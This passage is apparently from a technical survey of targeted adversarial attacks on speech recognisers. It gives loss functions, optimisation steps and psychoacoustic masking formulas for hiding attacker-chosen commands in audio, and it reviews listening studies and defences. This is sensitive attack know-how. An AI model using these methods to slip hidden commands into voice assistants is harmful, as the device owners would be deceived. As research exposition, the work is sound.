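CTC(x, p) = −log Σ Pr(π | x).

Suppose a clip has three frames and the network gives these probabilities:

| | a | b | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Frame 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Frame 3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Five alignments collapse to "ab": "a a b" (0.126), "a b b" (0.126), "a b ε" (0.036), "a ε b" (0.168) and "ε a b" (0.063). Their probabilities sum to 0.519, so the loss is 0.66 with natural logarithms. A real clip has far too many alignments to list, but they overlap heavily, and an algorithm that works through the frames in order can add up the shared parts once. The attacker can therefore compute the loss and its gradient quickly for any target sentence.

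### The first version of the attack

Carlini and Wagner wanted the quietest perturbation that produces the target sentence t:

minimise dB_x(δ) such that C(x + δ) = t.

C gives the recogniser's final transcript, and dB_x(δ) is the peak level of the perturbation relative to the peak of the recording. The altered samples must also fit into the 16-bit range. Gradient descent copes badly with this problem, because the transcript either equals t or does not, and nothing in the condition indicates which direction leads closer. Carlini and Wagner therefore solved a different problem:

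minimise ‖δ‖² + c · CTC(x + δ, t) such that dB_x(δ) ≤ τ.

The first term is the sum of the squared samples of the perturbation. The constant c sets how much reaching the target matters compared with keeping the perturbation quiet, and τ is a ceiling on the perturbation's peak. Minimising the peak directly tends to make the optimiser oscillate around a solution, so the attack minimises the sum of squares and uses the ceiling to limit the peak. The ceiling starts high, and each time the optimiser finds a perturbation that works, the attacker lowers it and continues from that perturbation, until the optimiser can no longer find a solution.

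The CTC loss is an imperfect substitute for the original condition. A loss of zero guarantees the target sentence, but the recogniser may output that sentence while the loss is still well above zero. In the three-frame example, "ab" is already the most likely text at a loss of 0.66. The optimiser continues to reduce the loss after that point, so the final perturbation works but may be louder than necessary.

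Carlini and Wagner used the chain rule to compute the gradient of the loss, working back through the network and then through the logarithms, mel filters and Fourier transforms of the front end. This gave them a direction in which to change each sample in the recording. Their attack adjusted the entire clip at once, which suits a recurrent network, whereas the earlier white-box attack on Sphinx built its audio one frame at a time.

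"Audio Adversarial Examples: Targeted Attacks on Speech-to-Text" tested its attack on Mozilla's DeepSpeech with the first 100 test clips from Common Voice, Mozilla's speech dataset. Each clip had ten wrong target sentences, chosen at random from those the recogniser could in theory produce from the clip. In all 1,000 attacks, DeepSpeech's transcription matched the target exactly. The mean distortion was −31 dB, so the perturbation's peak was about 2.8% of the recording's (10^(−31/20) ≈ 0.028). Distortion varied widely, with a 95% interval from −15 dB (18% of the recording's peak) to −45 dB (0.6%).

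Making one adversarial example took about an hour on a single consumer graphics card. The card could work on ten at once, which reduced the average time to a few minutes each.

### A quieter version, and what it gives up

If the target is "ABCD" and the recogniser currently writes "ABCX", only the last letter needs to change. The CTC loss still rewards the optimiser for making the A more like an A. Carlini and Wagner replaced it with a margin loss that stops pushing once a symbol has won. If z_i(s) is the network's score for symbol s in frame i, the loss for that frame is

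L_i = max( max over s ≠ π_i of z_i(s) − z_i(π_i), 0 ).

It is positive while some other symbol beats the desired one and zero as soon as the desired symbol leads. (The paper prints the two scores in the opposite order, which would reward the attacker for failing, but its text describes this version.)

The margin loss needs to know which symbol belongs in which frame, and trying every alignment would take far too long. So the attack runs in two stages. The first finds a working example with the CTC loss and records the most likely symbol in each frame. The second keeps that alignment fixed, starts from the perturbation already found and solves

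minimise ‖δ‖² + Σ c_i · L_i such that dB_x(δ) ≤ τ.

Each position now has its own weight c_i because some characters are harder to force than others. A single weight would have to be large enough for the hardest character, which would make the perturbation louder than necessary everywhere else.

These changes account for the lower mean distortion of −38 dB mentioned earlier, or about 1.3% of the recording's peak amplitude. However, the quieter perturbations are guaranteed to work only with a greedy decoder. For example, suppose a clip has two frames, the target is silence, and in each frame the blank has a probability of 0.6 and "a" has a probability of 0.4. The blank leads in both frames, so the margin loss is zero and a greedy decoder writes nothing. But silence has a total probability of 0.36, while the three alignments that collapse to "a" add up to 0.64. A decoder that adds up alignments,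 as beam search does approximately, will write "a".

An attack spends most of its time correcting the last few characters of the transcript. In *Weighted-Sampling Audio Adversarial Example Attack*, Liu, Wan and colleagues (2019) tracked the number of single-character edits between the transcript and the target during an attack on DeepSpeech. Going from three edits to none took 55% of the total time, and the last edit alone took 32%. Carlini and Wagner's weights cannot shorten this phase, because their second stage begins only after the first has succeeded. Liu and colleagues find the stretch of audio where the transcript is still wrong and give the perturbation more weight there. They recalculate the alignment as they go, and report that their method also works with beam search.

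They also altered only 75% of the samples. Their attack took an average of 251 seconds, reached −47 dB and succeeded on every attempt. They compare the 251 seconds with about 3,600 for Carlini and Wagner, but that is the time for one example run alone. Running ten at once had already cut the time per example to minutes, so the improvement in speed is less convincing than the improvement in loudness.

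### Dense text, music and silence

DeepSpeech can output at most 50 characters a second. When Carlini and Wagner used targets at that limit, every frame had to produce one character of the target. Only one alignment was possible, so the attack could use the margin loss from the start. The mean distortion was −18 dB, which means the perturbation's peak was about 13% of the recording's.

The host recording doesn't have to contain speech. Carlini and Wagner used the same method to make DeepSpeech transcribe five-second clips of classical music as sentences from Common Voice. This took 20,000 steps of gradient descent instead of at most 5,000, and the mean distortion rose to −20 dB, or 10% of the music's peak. With music, an attacker has to create the evidence for every letter, whereas speech already contains sounds close to many of those needed.

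Silence was the easiest target. The attack could remove any phrase from the transcript with a distortion below −45 dB, less than 0.6% of the recording's peak amplitude. The unmodified attack worked with an empty target, but accepting any mixture of blanks and spaces worked slightly better, since it lets the optimiser choose between the two in every frame.

### Why one gradient step does not reach the target

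The single-step attack that stalled on DeepSpeech is the fast gradient sign method. With a step of size ε, it changes the recording x as follows:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ loss(x, t)).

A single gradient step works when the loss falls almost linearly. Carlini and Wagner tested whether it does in audio, using a recording for which they already had an adversarial example. They measured the CTC loss along two paths of equal length from the recording, one straight to the adversarial example and the other in the direction given by the single gradient.

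At first, the loss fell faster along the gradient path than along the path to the known example, but then it levelled off and stayed high. Along the path to the known example, the loss kept falling until the transcript was correct, which happened only once the loss was below 10. So there was a solution nearby, but the gradient at the starting point didn't point towards it. The logarithm in the front end probably contributes, because its curve is steep at low energies and flattens as energy rises. A gradient measured in a quiet frequency band therefore overstates the effect of a larger change there.

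Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*, found the same pattern on DeepSpeech 2 and on a Transformer, a network that relates all parts of its input to one another directly. They aimed for specific sentences, using either a single step or seven smaller steps. With each sample allowed to change by 0.01, one step raised DeepSpeech 2's WER from 10.9% to 77.9%, and seven steps raised it to 97.5%. But the WER measured against the attacker's sentence stayed close to 100% even when they allowed changes twenty times as large, so more loudness did not make up for too few steps.

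A longer optimisation, which started with the same limit of 0.01 and took at most 125 steps, reduced the WER against the attacker's sentence to 5.1% on DeepSpeech 2. A similar attack on the Transformer reached 4.0%, although it started with a much higher limit. Żelasko and colleagues expected that the seven-step method would also come closer to its targets with more steps. One gradient step is therefore enough to spoil a transcript, but an attacker who wants a particular sentence needs repeated steps.

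### Why a little noise destroys the quietest examples

The attacker searches for the quietest perturbation that works, so the resulting recording only just makes the recogniser write the target sentence. With the margin loss, the desired symbol in each frame needs to score only slightly higher than the others. Faint random noise can reverse some of these small leads. Carlini and Wagner found that added noise removed the target transcript even when it was too weak to change how DeepSpeech transcribed ordinary speech.

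Noise disrupts an attack more easily when the target is a full sentence, because every character has to stay intact, whereas an attack on an image classifier has to preserve only one label. If each character independently had a 95% chance of staying intact, a 30-character sentence would stay intact only 21% of the time.

An attacker can make an adversarial example somewhat more robust by allowing a louder perturbation. Carlini and Wagner pushed the examples further inside the target region and optimised them over many random samples of noise, a method known as expectation over transformation. The results survived noise at −30 dB, but the perturbations were about 10 dB louder, which roughly triples the amplitude. MP3 compression needed a different method because its rounding steps have no useful gradient. They ran the real compression when computing the output, but treated it as changing nothing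 when computing the gradient. Individual steps were probably wrong, but the errors averaged out over many steps, though this required the extra 15 dB mentioned earlier. Playback in a room changes the sound much more than the added noise or MP3 compression does.

Liu and colleagues argue that altering fewer samples also helps, since most of the clip then remains identical to ordinary speech. Their approach doesn't require the attacker to guess what kind of noise will affect the example.

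### Recognisers that do not use CTC

Most of the attack can be reused against other recogniser designs. The attacker keeps the penalty on the perturbation and the limit on its peak, but replaces the CTC loss with the loss used to train the new model.

An attention-based recogniser has an encoder and a decoder, as Whisper does. For each piece of text, the decoder chooses which parts of the audio to use. This design needs no blanks and no sum over alignments. The loss is the cross-entropy of the target's pieces t₁, t₂, …, t_U:

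−Σ log Pr(t_u | t₁, …, t_(u−1), x + δ).

Each term assumes that the decoder has written all the earlier pieces correctly. In practice, the decoder continues from its own output, so the attacker has to get the first pieces right before the later ones matter.

*Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* applied this loss to Lingvo, Google's attention-based recogniser. The test paired 1,000 recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, with 1,000 other sentences of about the same length. Lingvo transcribed all 1,000 altered recordings as exactly the attacker's sentences, but it transcribed only 58.6% of the unaltered recordings without an error.

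A transducer, the design introduced in *Sequence Transduction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2012), uses one network to process the audio and another to process the text written so far. Like CTC, it sums over alignments with blanks, but it can write several letters in one frame, and it moves to the next frame when it writes a blank. *Advancing RNN Transducer Technology for Speech Recognition* (2021) gives the example of the word "CAT" and four frames of audio. Each alignment has seven entries, three letters and four blanks, which can be ordered in 35 ways. CTC would allow only seven alignments. The number grows quickly for longer sentences, but an efficient algorithm again computes the sum and its gradient, with work proportional to the number of frames times the number of letters.

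The attacker can therefore follow the gradient of a transducer in the same way, but there is much less evidence on how well this works. In *Exploring Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations to End-to-end ASR Models*, Lu, Han and colleagues (2021) attacked an attention model, a transducer and a CTC model, all with a Conformer encoder, which combines a Transformer with convolutions. Their task was different and harder because one four-second perturbation had to work on any recording. They did not try to keep the perturbation quiet.

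With the perturbation added to the speech, the attention model wrote "thank you" for about 99% of recordings. The transducer did so for less than 3% and the CTC model for none, even though the perturbation's peak was about twice that of the speech. The attention model failed because its decoder used only the first few seconds, wrote the target and stopped. The other two must process every frame, including the clean speech after the perturbation ends. Playing the perturbation before the speech instead raised the transducer's rate to between 35% and 38% but had almost no effect on the CTC model.

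Despite these figures, CTC models can still be vulnerable. Attacks on DeepSpeech, which also uses CTC, succeeded every time when the attacker could fit the perturbation to a single recording. Lu and colleagues found that perturbations fitted to one recording rarely work on others. Those made for the attention model worked on less than 3% of other recordings, on average. An attacker who can alter a file before it reaches a transducer has an easier task than Lu and colleagues had, and the transducer's loss presents no obvious obstacle.

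### From DeepSpeech to newer models

The DeepSpeech results are now mainly of historical interest. By 2021, Żelasko and colleagues had described the model family as behind the state of the art, and their Transformer made fewer than half as many errors on clean speech as DeepSpeech 2. Researchers continued to use the attack on other models. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, ran it with up to 5,000 steps on several recognisers trained on LibriSpeech, including versions of wav2vec 2.0, which learns from unlabelled speech before it learns to transcribe. They used 100 recordings for each recogniser.

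| Recogniser | WER on clean speech | Attack success | Average SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, attention | 5.0% | 66% | 14 dB |
| Recurrent, CTC | 6.2% | 91% | 23 dB |
| Transformer, attention | 4.1% | 100% | 37 dB |
| Transformer, CTC | 5.9% | 100% | 40 dB |
| wav2vec 2.0 (three versions) | 2.9% to 6.3% | 100% | 32 to 35 dB |

The newer designs were easier to attack and needed much quieter perturbations. Olivier and Raj could not fully explain this, particularly as the Transformers resisted a simpler untargeted attack better than the recurrent models did. The 66% for the recurrent attention model is not a reliable measure of its strength, because Olivier and Raj used the same settings for every model. Attackers who chose settings specifically for Lingvo, another recurrent attention-based model, fooled it in all 1,000 attempts.

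Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer (2024), in *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech*, obtained similar results with 300 examples per model and a limit of 3,000 steps. The attack succeeded every time on the versions of wav2vec 2.0 and a Transformer trained without added noise. The Transformer wrote the attacker's sentence after an average of 19 steps, and the final perturbations averaged −56 dB, or about 0.15% of the recording's peak. On two recurrent attention models, also trained without added noise, the attack succeeded in 88.3% and 98.3% of attempts, after an average of 454 and 107 steps respectively. Pizzi and colleagues found no clear connection between a model's WER on clean recordings and the attack's success rate.

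Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022), in *Watch What You Pretrain For*, simplified the attack by keeping the limit on the perturbation fixed instead of lowering it. They used it on wav2vec 2.0 and on two other models that learn first from unlabelled speech, HuBERT and data2vec. When they attacked each model directly, between 67% and 98% of the characters matched the target, with most models above 90%. These figures are lower than the 100% in the table partly because they give the average share of the sentence that came out right, rather than the measure used in the table, and because the attack ran for only 1,000 steps.

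The same kind of optimisation also works on Whisper. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) reports that attacks on wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper still typically use standard gradient-based objectives, often as one part of a larger system. It also reports that few methods train a network to produce a perturbation for a new recording in a single pass. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026) describes a white-box attack that also addresses playback through a loudspeaker.

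## Hiding the perturbation below the threshold of hearing

Carlini and Wagner's attack puts the same limit on the perturbation's peak throughout a recording, but listeners can hear a perturbation more easily in some parts than in others. An attacker who can predict this variation can put most of the perturbation where listeners are least likely to hear it. To make these predictions, attackers have borrowed the model of hearing that MP3 compression uses to decide which parts of a sound it can discard.

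### What people fail to hear

Attackers rely mainly on masking. In simultaneous masking, a loud sound (the masker) hides quieter sounds at nearby frequencies while it plays. In temporal masking, it hides quieter sounds shortly before it starts or after it stops. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) models temporal masking as an exponential decay that fades by 63% every 50 milliseconds after the masker and every 6 milliseconds before it. The model ignores masking more than 100 milliseconds after the masker or 20 milliseconds before it.

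Even in silence, a sound has to reach a certain level before anyone hears it. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Qin and colleagues approximate this threshold in quiet, in decibels, as

A(f) = 3.64 · f^(−0.8) − 6.5 · e^(−0.6(f − 3.3)²) + 0.001 · f⁴,

where f is the frequency in kilohertz. The formula gives 23 dB at 100 Hz, 3 dB at 1,000 Hz and −5 dB at 3,300 Hz, where hearing is keenest. (Zero decibels is a reference level, not silence.)

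Masking weakens with distance in frequency, which researchers measure on the Bark scale. Like the mel scale, it follows the ear's resolution. It divides the range from 20 Hz to 16 kHz into 24 bands:

b(f) = 13 · arctan(0.76f) + 3.5 · arctan((f/7.5)²),

again with f in kilohertz. One Bark covers about 100 Hz at the bottom of the range, 160 Hz around 1,000 Hz and roughly 700 Hz around 4,000 Hz.

### From a spectrum to a masking threshold

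Qin and colleagues cut the host recording into overlapping windows and compute the level of each frequency in each window. They can't know how loudly someone will play the recording, so they set its highest level to 96 dB. They then look for maskers, which are frequencies that are stronger than their immediate neighbours, exceed the threshold in quiet and have the highest level within half a Bark.

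Each masker raises the threshold around it. For a masker with level P at position b on the Bark scale, the threshold at a distance of Δ Bark is

T = P − 6.025 − 0.275b + S(Δ).

S is the spreading function, which describes how masking falls off on each side:

S(Δ) = 27Δ for frequencies at or below the masker (Δ ≤ 0), and

S(Δ) = (−27 + 0.37 · max(P − 40, 0)) · Δ for frequencies above it.

A 60 dB tone at 1,000 Hz lies at 8.51 Bark, so the masking threshold at the tone itself is 60 − 6.025 − 0.275 · 8.51 = 51.6 dB. The spreading function subtracts 27 dB from this threshold one Bark lower and 27 − 0.37 · 20 = 19.6 dB one Bark higher.

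| Position | Frequency | Threshold | Distance below the tone's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Bark below | about 850 Hz | 24.6 dB | 35.4 dB |
| At the tone | 1,000 Hz | 51.6 dB | 8.4 dB |
| One Bark above | about 1,170 Hz | 32.0 dB | 28.0 dB |

The model predicts that listeners will not hear a perturbation at the tone's own frequency with up to 38% of the tone's amplitude. The limit is 1.7% one Bark below the tone and 4% one Bark above it. Masking extends further above the tone than below it, and the difference grows with loudness. If the tone rises to 80 dB, the threshold rises by 20 dB one Bark below it and by 27.4 dB one Bark above it.

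Real speech has many maskers at once. The overall threshold adds up their contributions and the threshold in quiet as powers:

θ = 10 · log₁₀(10^(A/10) + Σ 10^(T_j/10)).

Two maskers that each contribute 30 dB at some frequency give 33 dB together. Qin and colleagues treat every masker as a pure tone. Noise-like maskers hide more sound than tones do, so this choice lowers the estimated threshold.

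### Scaling the gradient

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018), Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues used a threshold of this kind to attack Kaldi, an open-source recogniser. Kaldi's neural network estimates which part of which speech sound each frame contains, and a separate decoder searches for the most likely words.

In each round of the attack, the researchers compare the perturbation's level D with the threshold H at every time t and frequency k. The remaining room is

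Φ(t, k) = H(t, k) − D(t, k) + λ,

where λ is an extra allowance in decibels. They set negative values to zero, rescale the rest to between 0 and 1, and multiply the gradient by the result. If the threshold is 40 dB, the perturbation is at 30 dB and there is no allowance, 10 dB of room remains. Once the perturbation reaches 40 dB, the gradient at that point drops to zero. A second factor, which depends only on the threshold, directs still more of the change to places with strong masking.

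The attacker can also choose when each sound of the target sentence occurs. People can say the same words faster or slower, so many timings lead to the same transcript. Forced alignment, a standard tool in Kaldi, finds the timing that best fits the host recording, so the attacker doesn't have to change the recording as much.

On 70 recordings, the attack without hearing thresholds reached a word error rate (WER) of 1.4%, measured against the attacker's sentence. Adding the thresholds with a 20 dB allowance raised the WER to 64.3%, and forced alignment then lowered it to 36.4%. The perturbation's average excess over the thresholds fell from 11.6 dB to 7.0 dB with this constraint and to 5.5 dB with forced alignment, so alignment made the attack both more reliable and harder to hear.

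The allowance has a large effect, as the results for speech after 500 rounds show:

| Allowance λ | WER against the attacker's sentence | Average excess over the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| No thresholds | 2.1% | 10.1 dB |
| 50 dB | 7.0% | 6.7 dB |
| 40 dB | 11.1% | 6.5 dB |
| 30 dB | 16.4% | 5.9 dB |
| 20 dB | 36.4% | 5.5 dB |
| 10 dB | 92.7% | 4.7 dB |
| 0 dB | 138.2% | 3.1 dB |

With no allowance above the hearing threshold, the attack mostly failed. The perturbation still exceeded the threshold because changing one frequency can also affect neighbouring ones. Running 1,000 rounds instead of 500 more than halved the word error rate at 30 dB, to 7.5%, but raised the average excess over the threshold by about 1 dB.

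Schönherr and colleagues got their best success rate in a more forgiving test, which used targets with at most six speech sounds per second, allowed up to 5,000 rounds and stopped as soon as Kaldi's transcript matched the target sentence exactly. The attack worked on 98 of 100 speech recordings with a 40 dB allowance. The worst result was 91 of 100, for music with no allowance. Running 500 rounds on a ten-second recording took less than two minutes on an ordinary processor.

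Music hid the perturbation better than speech did. In music, the perturbation exceeded the hearing thresholds by an average of 4.9 dB when the attack ignored them and 2.0 dB when it was set to allow no excess, about half and two-thirds of the respective figures for speech. Carlini and Wagner had needed a higher peak for music than for speech, but they used a different recogniser and a different measure. A perturbation with a higher peak can be harder to hear if the music around it masks more.

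### Penalising only the excess

Qin and colleagues begin with a perturbation that already works. Their first stage resembles Carlini and Wagner's attack, with a limit on the peak that gradually tightens. The second stage drops this limit and minimises

ℓ_net(x + δ, t) + α · (average over k of max(p_δ(k) − θ_x(k), 0)).

Here ℓ_net is the recogniser's loss for the target sentence t, p_δ(k) is the perturbation's level at frequency k, and θ_x(k) is the host recording's masking threshold at that frequency. The second term is a hinge loss, so a frequency where the perturbation is 5 dB above the threshold adds 5 to the sum, and one where it is below the threshold adds nothing. The weight α rises while the recogniser outputs the target sentence and falls when it stops.

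The order matters because Qin and colleagues found it difficult to push a large perturbation under the threshold while fooling the network. If the perturbation is already small, much less of it has to be hidden. The hinge loss also pushes the perturbation back down wherever it exceeds the threshold, whereas gradient scaling only stops it from growing there.

The masked examples fooled Lingvo in all 1,000 attempts, which shows that masking need not lower the attacker's success rate when the file goes straight into the model. This does not prove that the hinge loss is better than gradient scaling, because Lingvo and Kaldi are very different recognisers and nobody ran both methods on the same one.

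### What listeners heard

Schönherr and colleagues first tested whether people could still understand the altered recordings. In a soundproof room, 22 listeners, none of them native English speakers, transcribed clips through headphones. Their word error rate (WER) was 12.59% for the original recordings and 12.61% for the adversarial ones. Nobody recognised any speech in the perturbations alone. When transcribing the adversarial clips, listeners wrote down no words from the hidden sentence except short, common ones that were also in the original.

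That test shows that listeners couldn't understand the hidden command, but not that they couldn't hear the perturbation, since people can follow speech through a fair amount of noise. In a second test, 27 listeners (after exclusions) rated sound quality from 0 to 100 against the original, using three recordings each of speech, music and birdsong. Masking improved the ratings significantly, but listeners normally still rated the original higher. The only exception was a clip of birdsong, whose masked versions often scored about the same as the original.

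This type of rating test, called MUSHRA, may not be the right one. *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples* (Vadillo and Santana, 2020) points out that audio engineers use it mainly for audio of intermediate quality and have other tests for small defects.

Qin and colleagues recruited 80 people online and excluded three who failed questions with obvious answers. Each person answered one of three questions about 20 clips or pairs of clips, and could replay them as often as they liked.

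| Question | Clean audio only | Carlini and Wagner's attack | Masked attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this clip contain any noise? (yes) | 19% | 66% | 23% |
| Which clip sounds more natural? (chose the clean one) | – | 82% | 66% |
| Are these two clips identical? (yes) | 85% | 24% | 76% |

In the first experiment, the difference between 19% and 23% was not statistically significant. This experiment comes closest to a real attack, because a victim rarely has the original for comparison. But when listeners had both clips, 66% preferred the clean one, compared with 50% expected by chance. If listeners who didn't hear a difference guessed at random, about a third of listeners heard one. In the third experiment, 15% of listeners thought two copies of the same clip sounded different, so the 76% for masked examples should be compared with 85% rather than 100%.

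Other masked attacks have done worse. In the 25-person study from *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, described earlier, listeners judged only 36% of the masked examples clean, compared with 77% in Qin and colleagues' study, although listeners in both studies judged about four-fifths of the originals clean. The 25 listeners were the researchers' colleagues and friends, and the question mentioned artefacts and manipulation, which may have made them more suspicious.

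The other clips in a test also affect whether listeners hear noise in a given clip. When Qin and colleagues made masked examples that still worked in simulated rooms, listeners heard noise in 83% of them. The same listeners heard noise in only 6% of the clean clips, down from 19% in the earlier test. The researchers thought the obviously noisy examples had made the clean ones easier to recognise.

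### Which measures follow perception

Listening tests take time, so many researchers estimate audibility with a number computed from the waveforms. The peak measure used by Carlini and Wagner compares only the loudest sample of the perturbation with the loudest sample of the original audio. Suppose the speech in a clip peaks at 10,000 and the background in a pause peaks at 50. Adding a steady hiss with a peak of 250 gives a score of −32 dB, even though the hiss peaks at five times the level of the background in the pause.

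Earlier work treated scores below −32 dB as acceptable, according to the demonstration page for Vadillo and Santana's *On the Human Evaluation of Audio Adversarial Examples*. The page includes examples down to −35 dB and describes such perturbations as easy to detect. In the study, 18 people judged universal perturbations for a classifier of spoken commands, and Vadillo and Santana concluded that the usual measures were unreliable. They chose universal perturbations because they considered those fitted to a single command undoubtedly imperceptible. Changing a classifier's label takes a much smaller perturbation than making a speech recogniser output a whole sentence, so results for command classifiers are weak evidence about recognisers.

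SNR uses the power of the whole clip, so it is the same whether the perturbation lies under loud speech or in a pause. Szurley and Kolter (2019), in *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks*, showed how misleading this can be. They attacked DeepSpeech with and without a masking term that penalizes the perturbation's energy less where the threshold is higher. With their settings, the penalty on energy is about 250 times smaller at a frequency with a 50 dB threshold than at one with a 10 dB threshold.

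Both versions worked on all 100 recordings. Masking made the perturbation louder, lowering the average SNR from 27.9 to 24.1 dB, but it raised the score on PESQ, an automatic measure of speech quality with a maximum of 4.5, from 3.3 to 4.0.

PESQ is probably more accurate here, since the listening tests also found that masking helps. Szurley and Kolter proposed it as a replacement for listening tests. That is risky because PESQ and the attack both rely on models of average hearing, so a high score may only mean that the two models give similar results.

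The Kaldi results show a similar mismatch between SNR and listener ratings. SNR was highest, at 21.8 dB, with a 20 dB allowance and fell to 19.4 dB with none, but listeners rated the examples with no allowance slightly higher.

Liu, Sang and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison of measures in *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack*. They asked 200 volunteers which of two altered music clips sounded more like the original, then calculated the correlation between each measure's ranking and the answers, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

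SNR reached 0.26 and PEMO-Q, a quality measure based on a model of hearing, reached 0.31. The best existing measure, which compares the internal representations of a music network, reached 0.44. A network the researchers trained on the problem reached 0.65, but they used simulated changes such as added noise, faster playback and shifted pitch instead of real adversarial perturbations. A small shift in pitch alters nearly every sample and greatly lowers the SNR, so SNR probably scored lower on this mixture than it would on added perturbations alone.

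Crude measures are somewhat useful for perturbations that are only added noise, as the listeners' ratings in *Parrot-Trained Adversarial Examples* suggested. *E2E-VGuard* (2025), which adds perturbations to recordings to stop speech generators from imitating a voice, cites a finding that the ℓ₂ norm matches perception better than other ℓₚ norms. The ℓ₂ norm is the square root of the summed squared samples, so for a given recording, a perturbation with a smaller norm has a higher SNR. *E2E-VGuard* limits this norm and adds a hinge loss like the one used by Qin and colleagues.

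STOI estimates whether people can understand speech, not whether they notice a change. High scores are also unreliable. Schwarzer and colleagues found that a low STOI score did mean unintelligible speech, but when they optimised for a high score on a target sentence, the result contained only a faint, robotic hint of that sentence, even with scores above 0.5 on a scale that runs up to 1.

An attacker can also fool networks that predict listeners' ratings. *On the robustness of non-intrusive speech quality model by adversarial examples* (2022) built perturbations that changed such predictions and asked 35 people whether they could hear any difference. Schwarzer and colleagues ran into the same problem by accident when they used learned measures as the goal of an attack, and the optimiser fooled the measure instead of making the speech unintelligible.

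Human judgement is still the best evidence, but the listening conditions have to suit the claim. *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* (2021) raises the same doubts as Abdullah and colleagues about online studies, and argues that proving inaudibility would require a soundproof room and controlled headphones. By this standard, Qin and colleagues' online results show that ordinary listeners often miss the perturbation, but not that a careful listener with good headphones would.

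### Why an average threshold is no guarantee

The masking threshold describes a typical listener and doesn't adjust for differences between people. It also depends on the playback level, which the attacker has to guess. In the formula above, an 80 dB tone hides a 59.4 dB perturbation one Bark higher. Turning the volume down by 30 dB lowers the tone to 50 dB and the perturbation to 29.4 dB. But quieter tones mask less of the range above them, so the threshold there drops to 18.3 dB and the perturbation becomes audible, according to this model. Turning the volume up can also make the perturbation audible in pauses, where only the threshold in quiet hides it.

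Timing also causes errors. Qin and colleagues used windows of 2,048 samples, or 128 milliseconds. If a word starts halfway through a window, the computed threshold also rises for the silence before the word, although masking before a sound lasts only about 20 milliseconds. Overlapping windows reduce this error but don't remove it.

Attacks also exceed their own limits on the perturbation. A hinge loss penalizes excess but does not prevent it, and Schönherr and colleagues deliberately allowed it. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025) uses the same kind of allowance, from 0 to 40 dB. At 40 dB, a perturbation can have 100 times the amplitude that the masking threshold permits, so readers can infer little from the use of a psychoacoustic model unless the paper also reports the allowance.

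### Leaving a margin below the threshold

Schwarzer and colleagues responded to these problems with stricter limits. They attacked four speech denoisers, networks that remove background noise from speech, and tried to make the output unintelligible. They added temporal masking to the model, used 32-millisecond windows and lowered all thresholds by 12 dB, which cuts the permitted amplitude to a quarter. They also replaced the penalty with a hard limit. After each step, they multiplied the amplitude of any frequency whose level p exceeded the threshold θ by 10^((θ − p)/20), which halves the amplitude if the level is 6 dB over the threshold.

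In a trial on one recording, Qin and colleagues' original thresholds gave the strongest attack but also the most audible artefacts. Without temporal masking, the attack needed thresholds 3.6 dB higher to be as effective.

For their listening study, Schwarzer and colleagues lowered the thresholds by 16 dB and recruited 15 audio and multimedia researchers. The listeners could understand the altered recordings reasonably well, but they could understand almost nothing in the output of three of the denoisers. In a separate ABX test, each listener heard a clean clip and an altered one and had to say which matched a third. They were right 59% of the time, with large differences between listeners and between clips.

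The 59% result was not significantly different from chance in the researchers' test, though they acknowledge that it might have been in a less conservative one. With only 15 people and 12 pairs, the study could easily have missed a small but real ability to hear the perturbation. The result is still good evidence that the perturbation is hard to hear, since these listeners were trained and could compare the clips directly.

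The same experiments exposed another failure of automatic quality measures. The researchers heard crackling in a sample when the thresholds were lowered by only 8 dB, but it disappeared under stricter limits. Most of the measures showed no significant difference between the settings.

Masking also works on models without a hand-designed front end. The denoisers that Schwarzer and colleagues defeated include Demucs, which takes the raw waveform. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* includes a masking term in its attack on wav2vec 2.0, which also works on raw audio. *Beyond L_p clipping* (2021), however, called earlier psychoacoustic attacks obsolete against such models and proposed one based on equalisation, which adjusts the strength of different frequency bands.

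Attackers can instead adapt the host recording to the perturbation. In *Disappeared Command*, Xu, Zhu and Yang (2022) create a sound that, on its own, a recogniser transcribes as the command, then search for music that masks it well. Most of their volunteers could not make out the command, even when they could adjust the volume. The music lowered the success rate against commercial recognisers from 81.6% to 69.3%. *Perception-Aware Attack* (2022) also uses music, but replaces the standard model of hearing with one derived from listeners' judgements, and reports significantly better sound quality than earlier attacks.

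Defenders also use the masking threshold. *Dompteur* (2021) tries to force perturbations above it so that people notice them. *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness of Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Dialogue Models* (2026) defends systems that can listen and speak at the same time, and assumes the attacker stays below the threshold. That assumption is reasonable if the attacker fears discovery, but an attacker has no need to stay inaudible when the victim is out of the room or takes the noise for a bad connection.

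## Surviving loudspeakers, rooms and live speech

The masked perturbations that fooled Lingvo in all 1,000 attempts went into the recogniser as audio files. When Qin and colleagues passed examples of this kind through simulated rooms, none worked. A perturbation played over the air to a phone or smart speaker must still work after the loudspeaker, room and microphone have changed it. Researchers have made such perturbations since 2018, but people can nearly always hear them.

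### What playback does to a perturbation

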